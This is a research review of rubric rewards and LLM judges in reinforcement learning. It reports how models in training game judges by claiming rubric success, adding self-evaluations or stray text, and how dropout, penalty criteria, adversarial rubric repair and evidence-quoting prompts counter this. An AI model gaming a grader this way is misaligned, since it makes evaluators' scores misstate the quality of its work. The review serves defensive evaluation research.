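Self-praise also appears when nobody deliberately rewards it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, during one training run, answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the derivation or explanation it asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight answers to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41% of cases. With GRPO, the model can't learn from a prompt when all eight scores are equal.

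To measure how much the claims had inflated the scores, the researchers had another judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade suspect answers. It had to ignore bare claims of success and quote the lines that supported its verdict on each content criterion. This addresses judge error but makes the judge's replies longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, limits opportunities to game the judge in another way. A program checks every criterion it can, and the judge sees only the material it needs for the rest.

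Another approach is to write the penalty into the rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) added criteria to discourage gaming after seeing models fool the judge with stray text and long self-evaluations. In the trial example, a rubric author might target a known bias of the judge by adding a criterion with a weight of −2 for "the answer comments on its own quality". The extra grading takes little compute, but someone has to notice each trick and write a criterion for it, and the judge has to apply that criterion correctly.

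The training method in *AdvancedIF* raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the paper's own benchmark by 6.7 percentage points. The benchmark used o3-mini as its judge, not the judge trained to supply rewards, so the gain does not come only from learning to satisfy the training judge. The method also included a specially trained rubric writer. The paper reports that each component helped, but the 6.7 points are their combined effect.

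Huang and colleagues (2025) also reported problems such as self-praise. They trained an open model, Rubicon-Preview, with "rubric anchors", a large bank of prepared rubrics. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that this model beat its base model on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, but did worse on IFBench and IFEval, which programs can check. Gaming would produce this pattern, but so would training data that put less emphasis on exact instructions.

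A log-reading agent could tell authors which penalties to write. The CHERRL researchers suggest this as a next step but haven't tried it.

### Rubric Dropout

A penalty works only against tricks that are already known. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reward for tricks in general. They argue that a fixed rubric gives the model a stable target, particularly when general criteria such as "well organised" recur across thousands of prompts. If a bulleted summary at the top always satisfies that criterion, every update reinforces the habit of writing one.

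Their method removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria from each rubric at every training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric. Otherwise, one summary of a trial might be scored on whether it reports completions and another on whether it reports withdrawals, and comparing their scores would mean little. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

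The mathematics suggests why this might help. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict for its group. Before GRPO rescales the scores, the answer's lead over its group has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

Dropout shrinks every answer's mean score by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. The variance of an answer's lead depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. A lead of 5 points on a single criterion has five times the variance of a lead of 1 point on each of five criteria. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for an answer that wins through one trick than for one that is better all round. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise would also slow learning of a single vital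 criterion, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care, and they suggest that a future version could exempt such criteria.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the Qwen3 models' answers to separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows the average scores Claude gave for steps 400 to 600, in percent.

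| Model | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly large. Those in medicine could be due to chance, because Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated only the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, and its second run averaged 23.1, so the 3-point gain in the table disappeared.

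The recommended dropout rate is 30% to 50% of the criteria. In the medical tests on the 8B model, removing 50% gave the best score. Removing 60% gave the worst, 27.7, which was slightly below the score with no dropout. But removing 20% did a little better than removing 40%, and all these differences are smaller than the gap between the two 4B runs.

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the model's score peaks. In science, the 8B model's score fell by 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5 without dropout, and by 16.4 points from a peak of 69.8 with 50% dropout. A developer who can run periodic checks with a stronger judge would therefore gain more from stopping near the peak than from training past it with dropout.

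Similar criteria can weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops or keeps each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4B medical model, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

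The method needs no extra judge calls, and the model's score on the full training rubric hardly changed. The method makes both judge errors and badly written criteria harder to exploit but corrects neither. If a rubric has no criterion against invented causes, every random selection of its criteria will lack one too.

### Testing generated rubrics

Missing and faulty criteria are a particular risk when language models write the rubrics, as they often do for large training sets. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested such rubrics on 169 tasks that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. An honest answer has to point out the problem. Each task comes with a hidden certificate listing what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The test has four steps:

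1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence, with no hint that anything is wrong with the question.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to grade this answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against the certificate.

The rubric counts as exploited if that attempt violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

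One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence reports no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%" because no trials existed. The attempt that claimed 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36. Claude Sonnet made the unsound inference when writing the rubric, so a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still reward the wrong answer.

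On 150 of the tasks, the exploitation rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that only required decisive answers failed on 64% of these hard tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven models did at least as badly. Qin and colleagues suspect that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria exactly which false claim to make.

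Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. The rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Rubrics written directly from the certificates were never exploited on the 45 hard tasks. The same certificates determined what counted as a violation, so this is weaker evidence that the rubrics resist gaming than an independent check would provide.

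The rates also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. They have no human labels for these answers, so they can't tell whether Opus 5 missed many violations or the other two were too strict. By contrast, changing the judge in the third step altered none of 60 final verdicts, though only ten of those cases involved a violation.

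Qin and colleagues didn't train a model on the rubrics, and their attacker could read them, which the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs could not. A small test without an attacker was more encouraging. Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and a rubric written by Opus was used to choose the best. The chosen answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other five tasks had none. Generated rubrics can thus be good enough for choosing among a few ordinary answers and still fail against a determined search for weaknesses. Long training may be closer to such a search than to choosing among a few answers.

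### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks of this kind to improve a rubric that a language model has written for a user's request. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change is justified and doesn't exclude good answers. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

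For example, a rubric might include only one criterion, that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks, so the repair is to add a check for that error. Such repairs fix missing and vague criteria, but only the ones an attacker finds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. A judge using the unrepaired rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers, probably because some of the resulting repairs penalised good answers. RubricArmor's rubrics also beat the unrepaired ones with five other judges, including models from Google, DeepSeek and Zhipu, so the repairs don't only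 work for the judge used to guide them.

The evidence from training is more limited. Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. They also improved on HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria weren't used in training. The highest-scoring of the three, Qwen3-4B, averaged 37.9 there, compared with 36.0 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 35.3 before training. However, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the results, and two models from the same company may share blind spots. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments tracked whether the training score and an independent score diverged, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't. They describe their results as "indirect evidence" of less gaming.

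RubricArmor's main drawback is that it needs several rounds of model calls for every rubric, although a developer runs it only once, before training. Mistakes by the quality judge can also end up in the rubric. *CARE* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics during training instead, when the model's actual exploits are visible. It looks for answers that score about as well as a trusted "anchor" answer but are much worse, then rewrites the faulty criterion or adds a missing one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues consider RubricArmor complementary to methods that act during training, such as Rubric Dropout, but they didn't test the two together.

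## Prompts that separate explicit support from reasonable inference

Repairing a rubric changes what a judge looks for, but the judge's prompt still has to specify how an answer can satisfy a criterion. "Credit only explicit statements" and "accept reasonable inferences" each apply one instruction to two different steps, the answer's inference from its source and the judge's inference from the answer. An evaluator can instead have the judge record what supports each claim, and decide afterwards which kinds of support count. A prompt that does this has five parts:

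1. The prompt names the purpose of each criterion and the standard of support.
2. The judge quotes its evidence.
3. The judge writes out any inference, and any outside fact the inference needs.
4. The judge labels the kind of support.
5. A separate rule turns the labels into a pass or a fail.

Versions of all five parts appear in existing judge prompts, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

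### Purpose and standard

A prompt's wording can leave open whether a reasonable inference counts as support, as two prompts in one paper show. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to detect claims that a document doesn't support, and compared it with much larger models. The larger models' prompt, adapted from earlier work, says that a statement need not be explicitly supported but "should be strongly implied" by the document. FaithLens's own prompt requires that "all information presented in the claim is substantiated by the document".

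A judge with the first prompt should accept "90 patients completed the trial", but it might also accept that the patients withdrew because of side effects, if it considers that strongly implied. With the second prompt, a careful judge would accept the claim about 90 patients, but a literal one might not. Neither passage states whether the judge may use outside facts, so a judge could accept or reject the true claim that the trial took place in Oslo. Si and colleagues don't compare the two wordings on the same model. Valjakka and colleagues provide better evidence that the standard matters. In their experiment, a change of rule cut GPT-5.4's wrongful rejections from 381 to 76.

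The standard must also specify how much of a criterion an answer has to cover. HealthBench's grading instructions and the prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used both tell the judge to fail an answer if any part of a criterion is missing, but not to require every example in a "such as" list. These rules only address completeness, so a prompt must still specify whether the answer has to state each point explicitly.

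Some criteria need more of this guidance than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same 931 criteria to research reports from three systems. The judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall, but on 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis and 14 to 15% for criteria that asked for a list of items or for depth. The categories come from a keyword search and overlap, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rubric author with limited time should probably start by clarifying the criteria that ask for analysis.

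A prompt can also list differences that the judge should ignore, and even a more capable judge may still need such a list. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate English requirements into logical formulas about what groups of agents can achieve, and had other models judge the translations against formulas written by experts. The strongest proprietary models were the least reliable judges because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases, even ones they had produced themselves. The open model Llama-3.3-70B agreed best with human experts.

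The reference formulas also allow for ambiguity. "Every agent can prevent a breach" could mean that each agent can prevent some breach, or that there is one breach that every agent can prevent. When a requirement has two legitimate readings, the reference contains a formula for each, so a judge has no reason to reject an answer merely for choosing one reading over the other.

The prompt for a second logic judge lists what to ignore. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate English premises into Lean axioms and prove a conclusion from them. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the axioms match the English, so Claude Opus 4.5 judged the match. Its prompt has a section headed "NOT errors", which covers omitting irrelevant premises and including axioms the proof never uses. Another section lists equivalent formulas,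 such as "not (A and B)" and "not A or not B".

Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge had still rejected some equivalent formulas, including kinds listed in its prompt, and had missed six real errors. They didn't run the judge without the list, so we don't know how many wrongful rejections the list prevented.

### Quoted evidence

Asking for a quotation makes a verdict easier to check. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method for scoring essays, summaries and other texts that requires such quotations. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which is then "locked" so that the judge uses the same version for every text. For each quality it scores, such as organisation, the judge must supply quotations and the number of the sentence each one comes from. Every quotation must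 be a "verbatim substring" of its sentence, which a program can verify.

This check catches invented quotations but doesn't test whether a genuine quotation supports the verdict. For example, a judge could quote "30 withdrew", which appears in the trial report, as evidence of side effects.

The instruction should ask the judge for the passages that support a claim, rather than a passage that repeats it. If a source reports that 30 of 120 patients withdrew and the rest completed the trial, the judge should quote that whole sentence to support "90 patients completed the trial", even though the number 90 isn't in it. A judge told to "quote where the source says this" would find nothing to quote and reject the claim.

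A judge can't quote missing information, but it can quote the place where a reader would expect to find it. In an example from Si and colleagues, a claim mentions the Lanham Act, a US law. FaithLens outputs an explanation that the document lists several other laws, such as the Truth in Lending Act, but not the Lanham Act. This is more useful to a human reviewer than a bare statement that the document doesn't mention it.

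Some criteria don't suit short quotations at all. RULERS therefore sorts its checklist items into four types:

| Type of item | Examples | Evidence the judge gives |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A specific fact, a grammar error | A quotation from one sentence |
| Span | Coherence, development of an argument | A paragraph and a supporting quotation |
| Global | Tone, overall flow | A short diagnosis with sample passages |
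| Weakly groundable | Implicit quality, subjective preference | Lower confidence, or a request for human review |

The last type is for cases where evidence can be real but hard to quote. The model that wrote the checklists hardly used it. In three test conversions of each rubric, it assigned no items to this type for three of the four datasets, and an average of two items in twenty for the fourth. The number of local items in the summary checklist also varied widely between conversions, with a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking the rubric keeps the judge consistent afterwards, but it also preserves any flaws in the conversion.

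### Written inferences and outside facts

Readers often make small inferences without noticing, and so can judges. One problem that Kim and colleagues used has the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo" and a conclusion about the last summer Olympic games. Connecting them requires the inference that the medals won in Tokyo were won at the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the games, which made the proof trivial, and the judge missed this. The judge's prompt required it to find the premise behind each axiom, but not to write the steps between them. Writing those steps might have exposed the change.

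For each claim, the judge should therefore quote the supporting passage, list the steps from it to the claim, and state any fact those steps need that the source doesn't contain. For the figure of 90, the only step is 120 − 30 = 90, which needs no outside fact. For Oslo, the judge needs the trial's location, which is given in the public register.

The outside fact has to be specific enough for the claim to follow from it. "Patients often leave trials because of side effects" is true, but it doesn't show why these 30 patients left. The prompt should require the judge to check whether the claim could still be false if the source and the outside fact were both true, and to reject the inference if it could.

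The judge's written record shows when the judge has filled a gap in the answer, which a bare "yes" would hide. If a criterion asks for the number of withdrawals and the record reads "90 of the 120 patients completed, so 30 withdrew", the judge has inferred a number that the answer didn't state.

The evidence that written reasoning also improves verdicts is mixed. Si and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that each contained reasoning, an explanation and a verdict, and it scored a macro-F1 of 82.6 across 12 datasets. Training without the reasoning lowered the score to 75.8, and training without the explanation lowered it to 81.2. But Seo and colleagues trained a similar model, ClearCheck, and found that it did equally well whether or not it wrote its reasoning first.

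Si and colleagues also asked ten large models to explain their verdicts. Nine models' scores changed by a point or less, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode lost 2.2 points. Both versions of the prompt already included instructions to reason step by step and give supporting evidence, so this shows only that a further explanation added little. None of these tests had the judge list outside facts separately.

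A written chain of inference is mainly useful for letting someone else check whether the steps hold. It does not prove how the judge reached its verdict, because the explanation may be a rationalisation, as Rao and Callison-Burch warn.

### Labels for the kind of support

The judge in Kim and colleagues' study labels two kinds of addition separately. "Fabricated world knowledge" is a common-sense inference that the premises don't contain, and "fabricated invented" is a made-up fact with no basis in the premises or in common sense. Either one makes a translation unfaithful. The labels correspond roughly to VeriGray's out-dependent and fabricated claims, although a common-sense inference isn't guaranteed to be true.

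Separate labels let evaluators change their minds later. In one set-up, GPT-5 first translated a problem and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the axioms, but it sometimes added new ones. The judge reviewed 105 such cases:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| World knowledge | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A contradiction, from which anything follows | 12 |
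| A mistranslation | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

Under the paper's rule, 103 of the 105 are unfaithful. An evaluator who accepts common-sense facts would count 86, and could get that number from the table without rerunning the judge.

However, judges often apply such labels badly. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested FaithJudge, with o3-mini as the judge, on the FaithBench summaries. It had to label each summary consistent, benign or unwanted, where "benign" meant that world knowledge supported the added information. Of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign, it labelled only 10 correctly, calling 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. Tamber and colleagues therefore use FaithJudge only for yes-or-no verdicts.

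Adding the third label also slightly reduced detection of the clear cases. With two labels, the judge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations. With three, it flagged 312 of them, labelling 294 unwanted and 18 benign. The share of consistent summaries it passed barely changed.

FaithBench's "benign" label is vague, which may account for some of these failures. But Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 much more exact definitions, and it still missed most claims that depended on outside facts. Neither study tried requiring the judge to name the outside fact before choosing a label, which might help because the judge would then base the label on something it had already written.

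### Examples graded by people

FaithJudge did much better on the ordinary yes-or-no task because it gave the judge examples. For each summary, the judge also saw nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the hallucinations and the relevant parts of the source. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The same model without examples reached 68.8%, the best result for any method without them. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also made slightly more wrongful rejections. GPT-4o also improved considerably with examples, but the small Llama-3.1-8B didn't improve.

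FaithJudge gives the judge annotations of other summaries of the same article, which is an unusual advantage because different models often make similar mistakes on the same article. To grade a summary of a new article, someone would first have to pay for annotations of other summaries of it. The method is therefore best suited to a fixed benchmark used to test many models.

More general examples can help too. When Si and colleagues added a set of worked examples to the large models' prompt, GPT-4o's score across the 12 datasets rose from 76.1 to 82.5, and o1's from 76.8 to 85.1. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a smaller gain with Gemini 3 Flash, which judged students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Adding five examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, fixing 54 wrong verdicts but introducing 32 new errors.

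On another of their tests, which used chatbot conversations, removing three examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each version once, so these small differences could be noise. The choice of judge affected accuracy far more. Gemini scored 60.4%, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%.

The most useful examples in a prompt that separates kinds of support would probably be near misses, such as a correct subtraction paired with an invented cause, or a paraphrased warning paired with one that is only implied. These pairs would show the judge where the boundaries lie, though FaithJudge and Autorubric don't test examples of this kind.

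### A separate rule for the verdict

Once the judge has labelled the support, a short program can decide whether the answer passes. In the *FaithLens* comparison, for example, the larger models chose between "Attributable", "Not Attributable" and "Contradictory", and the researchers counted both of the last two as hallucinations. Someone interested only in false statements might count only "Contradictory".

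If the judge has to give the verdict itself, it should do so after the evidence and labels. Language models write from left to right, so a verdict can't draw on a list that comes after it. The reply format in Kim and colleagues' prompt puts the true-or-false verdict before the list of errors. Opus 4.5 may have worked through the errors before it began the reply, but a model that couldn't do so would have to give its verdict before working through them.

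RULERS applies the same separation to scores. The judge gives each checklist item $j$ a mark $d_j$ of 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). For a quality with $n$ items, the share of possible marks is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n}.$$

Four items with marks of 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 5/8, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes $1+5\times 0.625\approx 4.1$, which rounds to 4.

Hong and colleagues then calibrate the result on 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression combines the scores for the different qualities into one number, and a second step matches percentiles, so a text at the 70th percentile of the judge's scores, for example, receives the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. The second step corrects a judge that is too harsh or too generous overall without changing the prompt, but it can't fix the order of two texts that the judge ranked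 wrongly.

### The trial example under three prompts

The following wording puts the five parts together for the trial rubric. It is an illustration, not a tested prompt.

> The summary is for someone who has not read the report. Use only the summary to find how many patients completed and how many withdrew. For each number, if the summary gives it in any wording, quote the words and write "stated". If the reader would have to work it out, show how and write "inferred". Otherwise write "absent". Next, list every factual claim in the summary. For each claim, quote the parts of the report it rests on, even if they don't contain the claim's own words. Write each step from the quotation to the claim, and any fact you need that is not in the report. Then label the claim "stated", "follows from the report", "needs an outside fact", "unsupported", "contradicted", or "ambiguous". Do not decide whether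 the summary passes.

The program gives credit for a number only if the judge wrote "stated". It applies the penalty if any claim needs an outside fact, is unsupported, or is contradicted, and it sends ambiguous claims to a person. Ideally, the judge would do the first task in a separate call that doesn't include the report, so it can't use the report to fill in missing numbers.

For comparison, suppose an over-strict prompt reads "credit only what the text explicitly states", and a loose one reads "accept reasonable inferences". Each prompt applies its instruction to both steps. The table shows the verdicts, worked out by hand, that a judge would reach if it followed each prompt literally. The three verdicts in each cell cover, in order, whether the summary gives the completions (+5), whether it gives the withdrawals (+3), and whether it makes an unsupported claim (−2). The score is the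 share of total weight.

| Summary | Over-strict | Loose | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 patients completed the trial and 30 withdrew." | Yes, yes, yes: 0.8 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 |
| "90 patients completed the trial." | Yes, no, yes: 0.5 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 | Yes, no, no: 0.7 |
| "The 30 patients withdrew because of side effects." | No, yes, yes: 0.3 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 | No, yes, yes: 0.3 |
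| "Thirty patients withdrew from the Oslo trial." | No, yes, yes: 0.3 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 | No, yes, yes: 0.3 |
| The report's own sentence, copied | No, yes, no: 0.5 | Yes, yes, no: 1.0 | No, yes, no: 0.5 |

With the loose prompt, the judge gives every summary full marks. It infers each missing number from the other number and the report, and accepts side effects as a reasonable guess. In GRPO training, these five summaries would provide no signal.

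The over-strict prompt penalises the correct subtraction. The summary that gives only the figure 90 scores no higher than a copy of the report, and the one that gives both numbers loses 0.2. A model trained on these scores would be rewarded less for doing the arithmetic for its readers.

The separated record also shows why two summaries with the same score failed. "Because of side effects" is unsupported, while "Oslo" needs an outside fact. If the evaluator later allows true outside facts, the Oslo summary can be rescored from 0.3 to 0.5 without calling the judge again, and the side-effects summary stays at 0.3.

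The copied sentence contains both 120 and 30 but leaves the subtraction to the reader. An evaluator who finds that acceptable can also accept "inferred", which raises the copy's score to 1.0. "90 patients completed the trial" would stay at 0.7, because nobody could work out the withdrawals from that summary alone.

Real judges don't follow prompts exactly. A judge might still label the side effects as following from the report, and the program would then apply a sensible rule to a wrong label.

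### Costs and new errors

The most predictable drawback is longer prompts and replies. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS used an average of 4,812 tokens per essay on one dataset, while a prompt that simply asked for a score used 1,421. Across the four datasets, RULERS used about two to four times as many tokens as the simple prompt. Si and colleagues estimate that splitting a text into separate claims also multiplies the cost of a check by two to four. Splitting changed the scores of the five large models they tried by no more than half a point.

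The extra cost may not matter in a small project. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on the judge for a 50-step training run, with a little over seven criteria per prompt, and could have afforded several times as much. For a large training run, an evaluator might request the full record only for criteria that often involve inference, or only for a sample of answers.

A more serious risk is that the judge invents a fact to complete its chain of inference. Suppose it writes, "This drug causes severe nausea in a quarter of patients, which explains why 30 of the 120 withdrew." The arithmetic fits and the fact sounds plausible, but the judge made it up, and as a result it labels the claim "needs an outside fact" instead of "unsupported". The claim then wrongly gets credit if the rubric accepts outside facts, though it fails under either label if the rubric accepts only the report.

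An evaluator who allows outside facts therefore needs to verify them, for example by requiring a reliable web page for each one, as Ding and colleagues did with their annotators. Someone also has to check the inference, because even a verified fact about nausea wouldn't establish why these patients left.

Requiring a quotation can bring back the literalism that the design is meant to avoid. A judge may look for the claim's exact words, fail to find them, and choose "unsupported" for a claim that follows from two separate sentences. The line saying that the quotation need not contain the claim's own words is there to prevent this, but a judge may overlook it.

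RULERS has a related weakness. It requires an exact number of quotations for every quality, even when the text has little to quote. The prompt tells the judge to lower its confidence rather than invent evidence. But a judge could fill the quota with real sentences that prove nothing, and the program would accept them.

A model in training could also exploit a requirement that the judge quote evidence. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a transparent, standardised evaluator may be easier to optimise against. The model might write "This summary reports how many patients withdrew", which a careless judge could quote as evidence. The trial prompt requires the judge to quote the words that give the number, and this sentence contains no number.

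### How much of the design researchers have tested

RULERS comes closest to testing the whole design, because Hong and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. The table shows agreement with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The first and third datasets contain student essays, the second summaries, and the fourth short texts generated from structured data.

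| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Without the locked rubric | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Without percentile matching | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| One direct score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One direct score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Removing the quotations lowered agreement on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05. The standard errors are about as large as these drops, so a benefit from quotations is plausible but not established. On ASAP 2.0, the standard error is 0.04 without quotations and 0.006 for the full method, which suggests that the test without quotations used far fewer essays.

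Calibration accounts for much of RULERS's advantage over a single direct score, and for more than half of it on SummHF and WebNLG. The remaining gap is large only on the student essays. That gap may overstate the checklist's benefit, because the regression could use several scores from RULERS but only one from the direct method. With the two Llama judges, RULERS wasn't the best method on SummHF even with calibration. All the judges in these tests are old by current standards.

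RULERS doesn't distinguish inferences made in the answer from those made by the judge, and it doesn't record outside facts. Its scores of 0, 1 and 2 measure how clearly a text shows some quality, so "partly present" could mean that the text covers half of a point or only implies it.

The evidence for the five parts is uneven. Valjakka and colleagues found a large effect when they tested the standard of support by itself, while Hong and colleagues found a small, uncertain effect of quotations. Written reasoning helped one small trained model but apparently not another, and FaithJudge's attempt at a separate label for world knowledge mostly failed. None of these studies directly tested the separate decision rule, although percentile matching, which also adjusts results after the judge has finished, helped on all four datasets. None combined all five parts either, so it is unclear whether naming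 the outside fact first would make the labels reliable enough for the decision rule to use.

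## Testing a judge prompt before relying on its scores

An evaluator can test any judge prompt, including the untried five-part design, on answers whose correct verdicts people have already settled. The results are most useful if they include the judge's error rate for each kind of support.

### A matched test set

If the test items that need an inference also come from longer documents, a judge might fail them because of the length. A matched test set avoids this by using the same source and subject for every item and varying only the support for each claim. The claims below all concern withdrawals in the trial report, which reads, "Of 120 patients enrolled, 30 withdrew and the rest completed the trial."

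| Kind of claim | Example | Verdict if only the report counts | Verdict if true outside facts also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Thirty patients withdrew." | Pass | Pass |
| Valid inference | "A quarter of the patients withdrew." | Pass | Pass |
| Needs outside knowledge | "Thirty patients withdrew from the Oslo trial." | Fail | Pass |
| Plausible but unsupported | "Thirty patients withdrew because of side effects." | Fail | Fail |
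| Contradiction | "Forty patients withdrew." | Fail | Fail |

The evaluator has to choose between the two rules before writing the test.

These items test how the judge checks an answer's inference from its source. Separate items are needed to test how the judge itself infers whether an answer meets a criterion. Suppose the criterion is "gives the number of patients who withdrew", and readers need to see the number. "Thirty dropped out" should pass. "90 of the 120 patients completed the trial" should fail because readers would have to work out the number themselves. "Some patients withdrew" and "this summary reports how many patients withdrew" should also fail because neither gives a number.

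In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams, Nagl (2026) recommends testing a judge prompt on variants of one real answer and deciding in advance how far each change may move the score. Padding must not raise the score, a faithful paraphrase must not change it, and removing the decisive reason must lower it. An instruction to the judge hidden in the answer must have no effect.

One set of five claims is far too small to estimate a judge's error rate. A judge that makes no mistakes on 20 items of one kind could still have an error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it makes no mistakes on 100 items, that limit falls to about 3%. The evaluator therefore needs many sources, each with its own variants, and should set some sources aside while revising the prompt, because the prompt may improve only on the examples that guided the revision.

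### Errors by kind of support

Suppose two prompts each produce 43 errors on 500 items, 100 of each kind, when only the source counts. These figures are invented:

| Kind of claim | Type of error | Literal prompt | Loose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Wrongful rejection | 2 | 1 |
| Valid inference | Wrongful rejection | 32 | 4 |
| Needs outside knowledge | Wrongful credit | 3 | 22 |
| Plausible but unsupported | Wrongful credit | 5 | 15 |
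| Contradiction | Wrongful credit | 1 | 1 |

Both prompts are 91.4% accurate, but they need different changes. The literal prompt needs an instruction to accept claims that follow from the source, while the loose one needs a limit on outside facts and guesses. A test containing only claims that the source states or contradicts would have revealed almost no problems with either prompt.

The table also shows that a judge's wrongful rejection rate depends on the kind of answers it grades. With the literal prompt, the judge rejects 2% of good answers if they all repeat the source and 32% if they all draw inferences from it.

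### How errors distort a pass rate

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 800 deserve to pass. If it wrongly rejects 15% of the good answers and wrongly passes 3% of the bad ones, it passes 680 good answers and 6 bad ones. The measured pass rate is then 68.6%, although the true rate is 80%. GPT-4o had error rates close to these in the fire-safety test by Chae and colleagues.

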